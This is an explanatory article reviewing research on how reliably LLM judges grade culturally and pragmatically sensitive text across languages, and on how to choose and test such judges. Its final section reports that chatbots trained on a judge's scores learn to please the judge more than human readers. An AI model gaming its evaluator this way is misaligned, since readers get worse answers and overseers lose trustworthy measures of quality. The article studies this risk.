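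The order does change on the study's other pragmatic measure. Here GPT-5-mini had to work out the original instructions from the finished conversation, for example whether the agent was junior or senior. The table shows the share it got right:

| Writer of the conversations | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
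| Command R | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1 mini came first in Estonian but tied for fourth in Finnish, while Llama 3.3 70B came fourth in Estonian and first in Finnish. By these figures, tau between any two of the languages is only 0.1 to 0.2.

Chung and Freienthal think the judge is the more likely cause, because the instructions were the same and other measures stayed stable. But a model can follow the same instructions better in one language than in another, so some of the reordering may be real, which they acknowledge they can't fully rule out. Human labels in all three languages would help settle this, but the study has them only for Estonian, where three native speakers reached only fair agreement on coherence (kappa = 0.385).

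Changing the judge probably wouldn't have helped, because five other judges did about as well as GPT-5-mini at recovering the instructions from the Finnish conversations. The Estonian readers also found many of the support agents too formal and said some phrases sounded like translated English. The judge's scores didn't directly cover these problems, and the study didn't test whether an LLM judge would notice them.

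Models can also change places when they only have to understand what a speaker means. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about irony, hints, jokes and other indirect language in English and Chinese. On questions written for testing, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B scored 78% and 80% in English. In Chinese, they scored 66% and 82%, a 16-point gap that an English-only comparison would have missed. But Gemini 3.5 Flash did best in both languages, with 97% in English and 95% in Chinese.

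Scores were lower on dialogue from television comedies. The eight models' average on English irony fell from 66% to 54%, and even Gemini's score on English humour fell from 100% to 78%. Cao and colleagues also found that the models were more likely than people to take remarks in these dialogues literally. A judge that takes "Be my guest this time" literally will accept a response in which the passenger says thank you and leaves.

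## Whose judgment counts as correct when cultures disagree?

A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with a reference pool, the group of people whose answers count as correct. Reporting accuracy as a single figure means assuming that each item has one right answer, no matter who supplies it.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two refusal emails in each of 100 pairs, without being told who the reader is. A Dutch group and a Japanese group of equal size label the same pairs, and the judge agrees with the Dutch group on 80 pairs and with the Japanese group on 40. Its accuracy on the pooled labels is 60%, which matches neither group's rate of agreement. A second judge that agrees with each group on 60 pairs also scores 60%, though it would be a worse choice than the first for Dutch readers and a better one for Japanese readers.

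The pooled figure also changes with the mix of raters. If 90% of the labels come from the Dutch group, the first judge's accuracy rises to 76%. If five Dutch and three Japanese raters vote on each pair, and each group votes unanimously, the Dutch answer always wins and the judge's accuracy is 80%. An Arena rating similarly depends on who voted.

The groups must disagree on at least 40 pairs, because wherever they give the same answer, the judge agrees with both or with neither. No single answer can match both groups where they disagree, so if they disagree on exactly 40 pairs, even the best judge can match only 80% of the pooled labels. A judge could do better only if it were told who the reader is and changed its answer accordingly.

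### Two groups that reliably disagree

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark built around this problem. Each of its 626 items pairs a computer-generated picture with a question that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Half the pictures show American food, clothing or architecture, and half show Chinese counterparts. The ratings depend on what people are used to. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, for example, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable.

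Five US raters and five mainland Chinese raters answered every question. Raters within each group agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.86 for the US group and 0.74 for the Chinese group. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture each picture came from, so they disagreed about how good or suitable things were, not what they were looking at.

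The researchers wrote the questions to be contestable, so the −0.12 doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. All ten raters were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, which probably made the groups more alike.

Six models that can read images then judged the same items. The table shows the average distance, in rating points, between each model's ratings and each group's. Each figure comes from whichever of ten prompts brought the model closest, so the results make the models look better than a typical prompt would.

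| Judge | American pictures, US raters | American pictures, Chinese raters | Chinese pictures, US raters | Chinese pictures, Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.54 | 0.68 |

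On the Chinese pictures, which model judges best depends on whether US or Chinese raters are the reference. GPT-5.5 was the furthest of the six judges from the US raters but the third closest to the Chinese. Llama 4 Scout was second closest to the US raters and furthest from the Chinese. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.6. Six judges are too few to establish a pattern, but generous scoring would produce one like this.

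Only 6% to 16% of the judges' ratings were 1s or 2s, depending on the model. Even on the 213 items that the US group rated 2 or below, the judges gave ratings that low only 10% to 24% of the time. US raters gave many of the Chinese pictures low ratings, so a judge that rates nearly everything 3 or higher ends up closer to the Chinese group, even if it doesn't share that group's preferences.

The judges also scored the American and Chinese pictures almost the same, rating the American ones just 0.16 points higher. US raters scored the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower.

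On the Chinese pictures, Chinese and American model judges were both closer to the Chinese raters. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points, although a developer might expect a model to suit readers from its own country better. A smaller check with 60 real photographs gave similar results, though the judges leaned less strongly toward one group. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

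### Telling the judge whose view to take

The ten prompts varied the language and the point of view. Switching between English and Chinese changed the judges' correlation with the raters only slightly, by less than 0.06. Telling the judges to answer as a typical American or Chinese person had more effect. When this persona matched the culture in the picture, the judges' scores differed from those of that culture's raters by an average of 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it didn't.

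The personas still left a large gap. On the Chinese pictures, Llama 4 Scout was the only model that an American persona moved past the midpoint between the two groups' ratings. On the items that US raters had marked low, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings to only 22–27%.

Showing each judge five pictures with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, did not help. The judges gave Chinese pictures no more low ratings than before, but gave more 5s. Their ratings also moved further from those of the US raters, even when the examples came from US raters. With an American persona, the examples undid much of the persona's effect. A developer who shows a judge a few emails rated by local readers therefore can't assume that it will adopt those readers' standards.

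A persona can even move a judge's ratings in the wrong direction. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared each model's ratings with those of people grouped by gender, age, race and education. With no persona, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated raters.

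Asian raters scored the emails' politeness 0.027 below average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as an Asian person raised their scores by 0.029. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the models' scores in the same direction as the real group's.

Personas still often brought the politeness scores closer to people's, but this had little to do with the group. Without personas, the judges were too harsh, averaging 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so almost anything that raised their scores helped. A developer who saw only the closer match could wrongly conclude that the judge had learned the group's view. The models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, and leading models may follow personas better.

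Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated the same comment for offensiveness. Both groups averaged 0.375, but the men all chose the second or third step of the scale, while two women found the comment not offensive, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. A judge that reports 0.375 matches both averages but does not show that one woman found the comment very offensive.

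### Which reply suits Chinese and Japanese readers?

Readers can also disagree about written replies. Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, compared three ways of having a model draft a reply in ten situations. The "Direct" method passed the request straight to the model. "Rule" added a general instruction to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. "PragAlign" first sorted out what was known about the situation and, if an important detail was missing, asked the user one question.

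Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers ranked the replies from 1 (most appropriate) to 3, each group in its own language:

| Method | Chinese, average rank | Chinese, ranked last | Japanese, average rank | Japanese, ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 47% | 1.87 | 17% |
| Rule | 2.08 | 41% | 2.17 | 47% |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 12% | 1.97 | 37% |

Chinese readers clearly preferred PragAlign. Japanese readers had no clear favourite, though Direct had the best average rank. The two groups favoured the same method in five of the ten situations; random choices would have matched in three or four. They tended to agree about how a reply handled facts and commitments, but differed over brevity, boundaries and how much to explain.

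Three people can't represent Japanese readers, and the differences between methods in their ratings could easily be due to chance. The wording of the translated replies may also have differed in quality. But the study shows a risk of testing a judge only against the Chinese ratings. A judge that learned to mark down the Direct replies would score well, even though the Japanese readers seldom ranked them last.

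### One local majority for each country

When a test covers more than two countries, a developer can compare the judge with the majority in each. Ayad and colleagues did this in their test of AI behaviour, in which 60 people across 12 countries each labelled 31 exchanges, giving 1,860 labels. The exchanges covered 11 questions about where a problem behaviour begins, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes an answer balanced.

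The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter about answers that invoked a stereotype. According to the paper's text, four questions drew opposing answers, while according to a caption, eight drew all three possible answers ("yes", "partially" and "no").

Some of this variation may not be cultural. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a separate set of exchanges for each country, so raters in different countries judged different texts. It also wrote a reason for each possible answer, which could have swayed the raters. Everything was in English, and each country had only five raters.

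The 12 countries could also fail to agree on a question even if their people held the same views. Each country's answer to a question rested on about 14 labels (31 exchanges times five raters, divided by 11 questions). If 60% of people in every country would say "yes" and the rest "no", and the labels were independent, all 12 majorities would be "yes" only about 4% of the time. Unanimous agreement on only one of the 11 questions is therefore weak evidence that the countries have different standards.

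The judges matched the local majority best where the raters agreed with each other. That agreement ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.543 in Nigeria to 0.103 in France. With agreement as low as in France, a different five raters could easily have produced different majority answers, so even a judge that understood French views well would often have been marked wrong.

### Comparing a judge with one more person

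Across the 12 countries, the raters' average agreement with each other was only 0.280, while the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 0.633 agreement with the local majorities. The researchers compared the judge with a majority, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared each rater with another individual, so the judge's higher score doesn't mean that it understood local views better than local people did.

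The size of this advantage is easy to calculate for correlations. If a judge has an average correlation of $r_{JH}$ with individual people, and the people have an average correlation of $r_{HH}$ with each other, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ people is roughly

$$r_{JH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. On one criterion, the LLM judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with individual people's scores, while people's scores had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of three people instead, the judges' correlation rose to 0.519, as the formula predicts. The judges then seemed to do better than the people, though the judges' scores hadn't changed.

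In the main comparison, five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used three criteria. Task quality was whether an answer met requirements that a reader could check. Linguistic acceptability was about the language, and hallucinations were made-up content. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters:

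| Criterion | Two people | Judge and person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

The judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on task quality. That figure fell to 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, which the researchers class as subjective even though some made-up facts can be checked. The judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, so they evidently shared a standard different from people's. A developer who sees five judges agree about an email shouldn't take that as a sign that its reader would agree.

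Adding more judges helps less than adding more people. Mukherjee and colleagues held one person out and compared that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, where a smaller angle means closer agreement and the cosine of the angle is the correlation. The table converts these to correlations, and the last column estimates how five people would have done if the extra people were like the original three:

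| Criterion | One judge | One person | Average of five judges | Average of five people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

On the two subjective criteria, five judges together did slightly worse than one person. The researchers project that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40 and 0.43, because averaging doesn't remove a bias the judges share.

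The five judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are old models for late 2026. In a second dataset, on health advice in three Indian languages, GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of just 0.123 with people's. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, reached 0.184 after further training and with human-rated examples in its prompt. Examples seem to have helped here, unlike in VOIR DIRE, but both correlations are very low. The dataset also combines its human ratings into one score per answer, so it can't show how closely another person's scores would have matched them.

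### When several answers are acceptable

A judge can also score poorly because the standard is in dispute. A reader may find both refusal emails suitable but have to choose one. If the judge also rates both as suitable but chooses the other, the test wrongly counts a disagreement.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forced choices lose information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 40% of readers accept only the indirect email, 30% accept only the direct one and 30% accept either. If those who accept either split evenly, 55% will choose the indirect email and 45% the direct one. The result would be the same if 55% accepted only the indirect email and 45% only the direct one. But the direct email suits 60% of readers in the first case and only 45% in the second. To tell these cases apart, the developer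 has to offer "both are suitable" as an answer.

Requiring raters to choose a single answer can change which judge looks best. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked second from the bottom under this forced choice, but it was the best judge when raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first under forced choice, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. Across 11 tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method chose.

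Sometimes, though, a judge accepts only one answer when people accept several. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had accepted as different but valid, but only about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. Human raters also disagreed about correctness in 27% of the cases where two judges disagreed, 8.4 times as often as where the judges agreed. Developers can therefore use disagreement between judges to help find disputed items.

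Comparing an AI judge with a held-out human rater helps show whether low agreement comes from a disputed standard or a poor judge, because both face the same dispute. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three sets of human ratings from software engineering, where people also disagree about qualities such as clarity. In the set that rated descriptions of code changes, the six raters differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half the items. In all three sets, the best AI judge from the original study agreed with the other raters less than a held-out person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

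AI judges seemed to do better than people on some of the most disputed items. When researchers put a person in the judge's place, they found the same apparent advantage on one criterion for summaries of code. They had selected these items because a particular group of raters disagreed on them, so members of that group were bound to look inconsistent, and anyone outside it, whether a person or a model, would look better by comparison.

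The Indian results also suggest that disagreement among people only partly explains the judges' low scores. People agreed with each other only modestly on linguistic acceptability, but the judges fell well short of even that level. For the African stories, Ochieng and colleagues report that agreement among readers ranged from 0.81 for Hausa to 0.33 for Xichangana, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge's low score therefore means less for the Xichangana stories.

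The held-out person also has to come from the same reference pool. On VOIR DIRE's Chinese pictures, the US group's ratings differed from the Chinese group's by an average of 2.16 points, more than those of any of the six judges at their best. If American raters were the standard, all six would look like good judges of Chinese taste, but a Chinese rater would be a much harder standard to meet.

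## How should a judge be chosen for a cultural or pragmatic task?

The most reliable way to choose a judge is to test a few candidates on the task itself. For the emails to Japanese suppliers, a developer could:

1. Use leaderboards only to make a shortlist, and add one or two cheaper models.
2. Have local readers label matched pairs of adapted and unadapted emails, and set some of the pairs aside.
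3. Decide what score a judge has to reach before testing any.
4. Test every candidate in each language, with the prompt and answer format it will use in practice.
5. Test the winner once on the pairs set aside.
6. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of email changes.

The shortlist should include cheaper models because they are sometimes the best judges. In *CultureConverse* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations set in East and Southeast Asia, the best single judge was GPT-5 mini. If possible, the shortlist should exclude models related to the one that writes the emails. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human choices on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the 12 cases where a judge assessed answers from its own model family, it favoured those answers by 5 to 11 percentage points.

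Local readers, not a model, should decide which pairs stay in the test. For one experiment, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write 100 sets of appropriate, generic and opposite answers, then kept the 71 that the same model ranked as intended. This produces clear examples quickly, but it would give GPT-5.6 Sol an unfair advantage if it were one of the candidate judges.

The answer format matters because a judge can be chosen for its performance on one task and then used for another. Ayad and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash based on how well it assigned one of three labels to short exchanges. They then had it score whole conversations from 1 to 10, a task the human labels didn't cover.

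The prompt can matter as much as the model. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts for each of 35 combinations of a language and a criterion, such as naturalness in Hindi. The same judge came first with all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations. A developer who rewrites the prompt after choosing a judge may therefore no longer have the best judge.

### How many pairs does the test need?

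Suppose a judge picks the adapted email in 60 of 100 pairs. If $\hat p$ is the share it gets right and $n$ is the number of pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}}=0.60\pm0.096$$

The judge's true accuracy could be from about 50%, the same as guessing, to about 70%. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 370 pairs, and 3 points takes about 1,000.

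The formula assumes the pairs are independent, so 100 pairs should come from 100 different requests. In *PRIMEAPE*, the 200 Hindi pairs come from only 20 requests, each with five answers that form ten pairs. A judge that misinterprets one request can get up to ten pairs wrong, so the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is a little easier, because only the pairs where one is right and the other wrong matter. Suppose judge A gets 70 of 100 right and judge B gets 60, with A alone right on 20 pairs and B alone right on 10. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20–10 about 10% of the time, so even this ten-point lead isn't firm evidence that A is better.

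Testing many candidates and picking the best tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the top score is partly luck. If ten judges all had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors, the best score would average about 67% or 68%. The effect is smaller for real judges because they share many errors. Testing the winner on new pairs gives a fairer estimate, and the same applies to choosing the best of several prompts.

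### What should the pass mark be?

One option is to set a minimum accuracy and require the whole 95% interval to lie above it. For a minimum of 70%, a judge would need 79 correct out of 100, or 298 out of 400. The smaller test would reject many good judges, since one with a true accuracy of 75% would pass only about a fifth of the time.

The right minimum depends on the job. It can be lower for comparing two chatbots over thousands of emails than for choosing which email to send to a supplier, because random errors average out over a large sample.

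Another option is to test whether the judge does about as well as one more reader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test for this, but it requires the same readers to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It takes labels from at least three readers per item, replaces one of those labels with the judge's and measures how much the group's agreement changes. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the readers' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement has to stay above 0.56 when the judge is in the group. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

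Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, and this rose to 95 when each used the best of five prompting methods. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since five attempts give a judge more chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough to test a judge.

Passing means only that the judge is about as good as a typical reader in the group. If most readers prefer indirect refusals, a judge can pass and still be wrong for the founder in Osaka. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter, and recommend using it only where readers' agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among Ayad and colleagues' French raters was 0.103 on a similar measure, so passing such a test there would mean little.

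### Giving the judge the norm

If no candidate passes, the first remedy to try is stating the reader's expectations in the prompt. The judge then only has to check the email against a stated convention.

Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol judge, given the norms in its prompt, agreed with two annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.732 against 0.700). The comparison covered only 100 answers, and it doesn't show how much the norms helped because nobody scored the answers without them. The etiquette test by Singh, Pathak and colleagues did include that kind of comparison, and the models were much more accurate when given the specific rule than when given only the country's name. However, those models were judging behaviour in short stories rather than grading answers.

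A written norm can also make a judge too strict. Arif and colleagues had two open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, judge whether advice followed a documented norm. They compared the models' judgments with those of three annotators, who each labelled 35 examples. The judges agreed with the annotators about 86% of the time (kappa 0.72 to 0.73). The annotators accepted 96% of the advice that the judges accepted, but also about a quarter of the advice that the judges rejected. A developer could let such a judge approve emails by itself and have a person review the ones it rejects.

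The norm should come from local readers, since models may follow a false one. The norm should also include common exceptions, or the judge will apply it to everyone in the country.

### Side-by-side grading, rubrics and examples

*MENLO* tested three other changes to the prompt. It recruited native speakers from the region where people use each of its 47 language varieties, screened them with a test and had at least three of them grade each answer from 1 to 5. The annotators followed a written rubric for fluency, tone, local tone or local facts, and their agreement was high, at 0.84.

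Eight models then graded the answers, and the researchers checked how often the two grades in each pair gave the same result as the human grades: first answer better, second answer better, or a tie. Averaging the published results over the eight models gives:

| What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no rubric | 39.1% |
| One answer and a rubric | 41.5% |
| One answer, a rubric and three graded examples | 41.7% |
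| Both answers, no rubric | 55.8% |
| Both answers and a rubric | 56.8% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Showing the judge both answers together helped far more than the rubric, and the examples added almost nothing. Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding ties, since a judge that grades answers separately on a five-point scale will often give both the same grade. Showing both answers is also free, so developers should do it whenever they have two answers to the same request.

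The rubric still matters for the human readers, whose labels determine which judge is chosen. The models in this experiment are also old now (the strongest were GPT-4.1 and o3), and newer ones may make better use of a rubric.

Asking the judge to explain its verdicts is a less reliable way to improve them. In *PRIMEAPE*, asking for reasons raised the judges' average score by 1.4 points when they rated all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they rated each one separately. The gain came mostly from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict unless asked for reasons, while six of the other nine got worse.

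Reading a judge's explanation is also a poor way to check its verdict. When a judge was wrong, people who read only its explanation could tell which answer it had chosen 87% of the time, and the explanation pointed to the correct answer only 2% of the time. A clear argument for the wrong email could easily persuade a developer who doesn't know Japanese business manners.

### Training a judge for the task

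A developer with enough labelled examples can train a judge. *MENLO* trained two open models on about 4,400 pairs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded grades matching the human ones. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.6% for Llama 4 Scout and from 57.1% to 60.0% for a Qwen model. The Qwen model has only 4 billion parameters, yet it ended slightly above GPT-4.1's 59.2%. Training on the English examples alone made the judge worse across the 47 varieties than leaving it untrained.

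Even after training, the small Qwen judge's accuracy ranged from 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali to 82% in Turkish. The test has fewer than 40 pairs per variety, so chance could account for much of that range. Even so, the average is not a safe estimate of the judge's accuracy in either language.

Two studies from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu tested judges trained for cultural translation. In *Culture-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models translate Chinese comments into English. One commenter on a post about a tennis tournament wrote that "Ziwei" has no fighting spirit. Ziwei is a well-known television character, but here the name is fans' nickname for the player Alexander Zverev. A judge without this information can't tell a good translation of the comment from a bad one.

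The researchers trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 200,000 translations. People had labelled 40,000 of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled the rest. They added a search step that looks up slang and names and gives the judge short notes. On 432 human-labelled translations, the judge correctly classified 77.3% as working or not (kappa = 0.55), and the search step accounted for 4.2 points of that accuracy. The notes serve the same purpose as a written norm and can cover slang newer than the judge's training.

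The second study, *Beyond Words Alone* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training a judge may add little to a simple yes-or-no decision. In this study, the translator may need a picture as well as the text to understand a post. On 498 translations, the trained judge was right 78.1% of the time and the untrained model it was built from 77.3%, a difference of about four translations. Training helped more with four-level scores, raising accuracy from 39.8% to 52.2%.

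The two judges also made different errors. The trained one caught only 56% of the bad translations, while the untrained one caught 72% but rejected more good ones. A developer who mainly wants to stop bad emails might prefer the untrained model. Training makes the most sense for a developer who has thousands of human labels and needs fine-grained scores for one lasting task.

### Do several judges do better than one?

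In *PRIMEAPE*, taking a majority vote among several judges to cancel out their errors did not beat the best single judge. Mikhailov and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" even if one of them is rare. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4. A majority vote of the best five scored 48.9, and a vote of all 12 scored 45.7.

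The judges made too many of the same errors for voting to help. The best five agreed with each other (kappa = 0.46) more than they agreed with people (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict but the human annotator chose a different one, most often a tie. Picking judges from different companies wouldn't have helped much either, because judges from the same model family agreed with each other barely more than unrelated judges did.

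One annotator assigned each label in *PRIMEAPE* and a second person reviewed it, so another reader might have agreed with the judges on some of these errors. The judges are also models from 2025 or earlier. Still, a panel has to beat its best member on the readers' labels to justify its cost.

Using several judges can also help a developer choose which cases to send to local readers. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed far more often about answers on which two judges disagreed, so those cases are worth sending. This won't catch the errors that all the judges share, so the developer should also send a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

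### Testing in every language

Researchers often skip the test in the languages where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research. Of 650 papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data.

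Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human labels or an answer key in at least one language, sometimes only English. One built a judge for conversations in five languages but checked it against people only on the English ones. Eight papers made no such comparison. One of these translated MT-bench into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on the English original. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family. The survey covers the archive only up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since.

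The survey ends with a checklist for researchers, and most of it applies equally to a developer:

- Would a simpler measure work as well as an LLM judge, or alongside it?
- Did people check the judge in every language it will grade, and are there margins of error for each?
- Who were the human raters, how well did they know the language and the subject, and what were they paid?
- Does the evaluation allow for disagreement among the raters?
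- Does it consider cultural differences that language alone doesn't capture?

The checklist also includes whether researchers reported results for several judges. Given the results in *PRIMEAPE*, such comparisons are more useful for finding the right judge than for building a panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 12 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion, and eight other judges split the remaining 23. Some of those wins are probably luck, since each language other than English had only 86 to 200 comparisons. Still, a developer who tested only in English could not have found out whether a different judge was better in another language.

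### What it costs and when people still have to judge

*PRIMEAPE*'s annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per comparison, or about $5 each. At that rate, having three readers label 100 pairs would cost $1,500 per language, and 370 pairs would cost $5,550. Readers who only choose the better of two emails should be quicker, because *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators also checked facts and wrote reasons for five separate choices. But a developer also has to find the readers and should expect to lose some pairs, since the annotators rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish comparisons.

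Most of this is a one-time cost. The same labels can test next year's models for little more than the price of running them, as long as the developer keeps the pairs private so that new models don't learn the answers in training. Labeling a few new pairs each year would show whether the readers' conventions have changed.

Testing candidate judges isn't worth it for a small job. A company that sends 200 important emails a year could pay local readers to check them all for less than it would cost to find a good AI judge. People also have to do the judging when no candidate passes, or when a single mistake could lose a customer. If the readers can't agree, the developer first has to ask a clearer question or decide whose view counts.

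Human checks matter most when a developer uses the judge's scores to train a chatbot, because the chatbot can learn to write answers that the judge scores highly instead of answers that readers prefer. *MENLO* used one of its trained judges to improve a small Qwen model. A second trained judge, not used in that training, rated the new answers 0.86 points higher on the five-point scale in ten languages. Human raters put the gain at only 0.36.

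Training a chatbot with the wrong judge can make it worse. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a general-purpose reward model, its score on the cultural norms of CultureForest fell from 56 to 24. Training with a reward model that had learned cultural preferences raised the score slightly, from 56 to 58. On the researchers' own test, however, the general-purpose reward model raised the average from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the decline.
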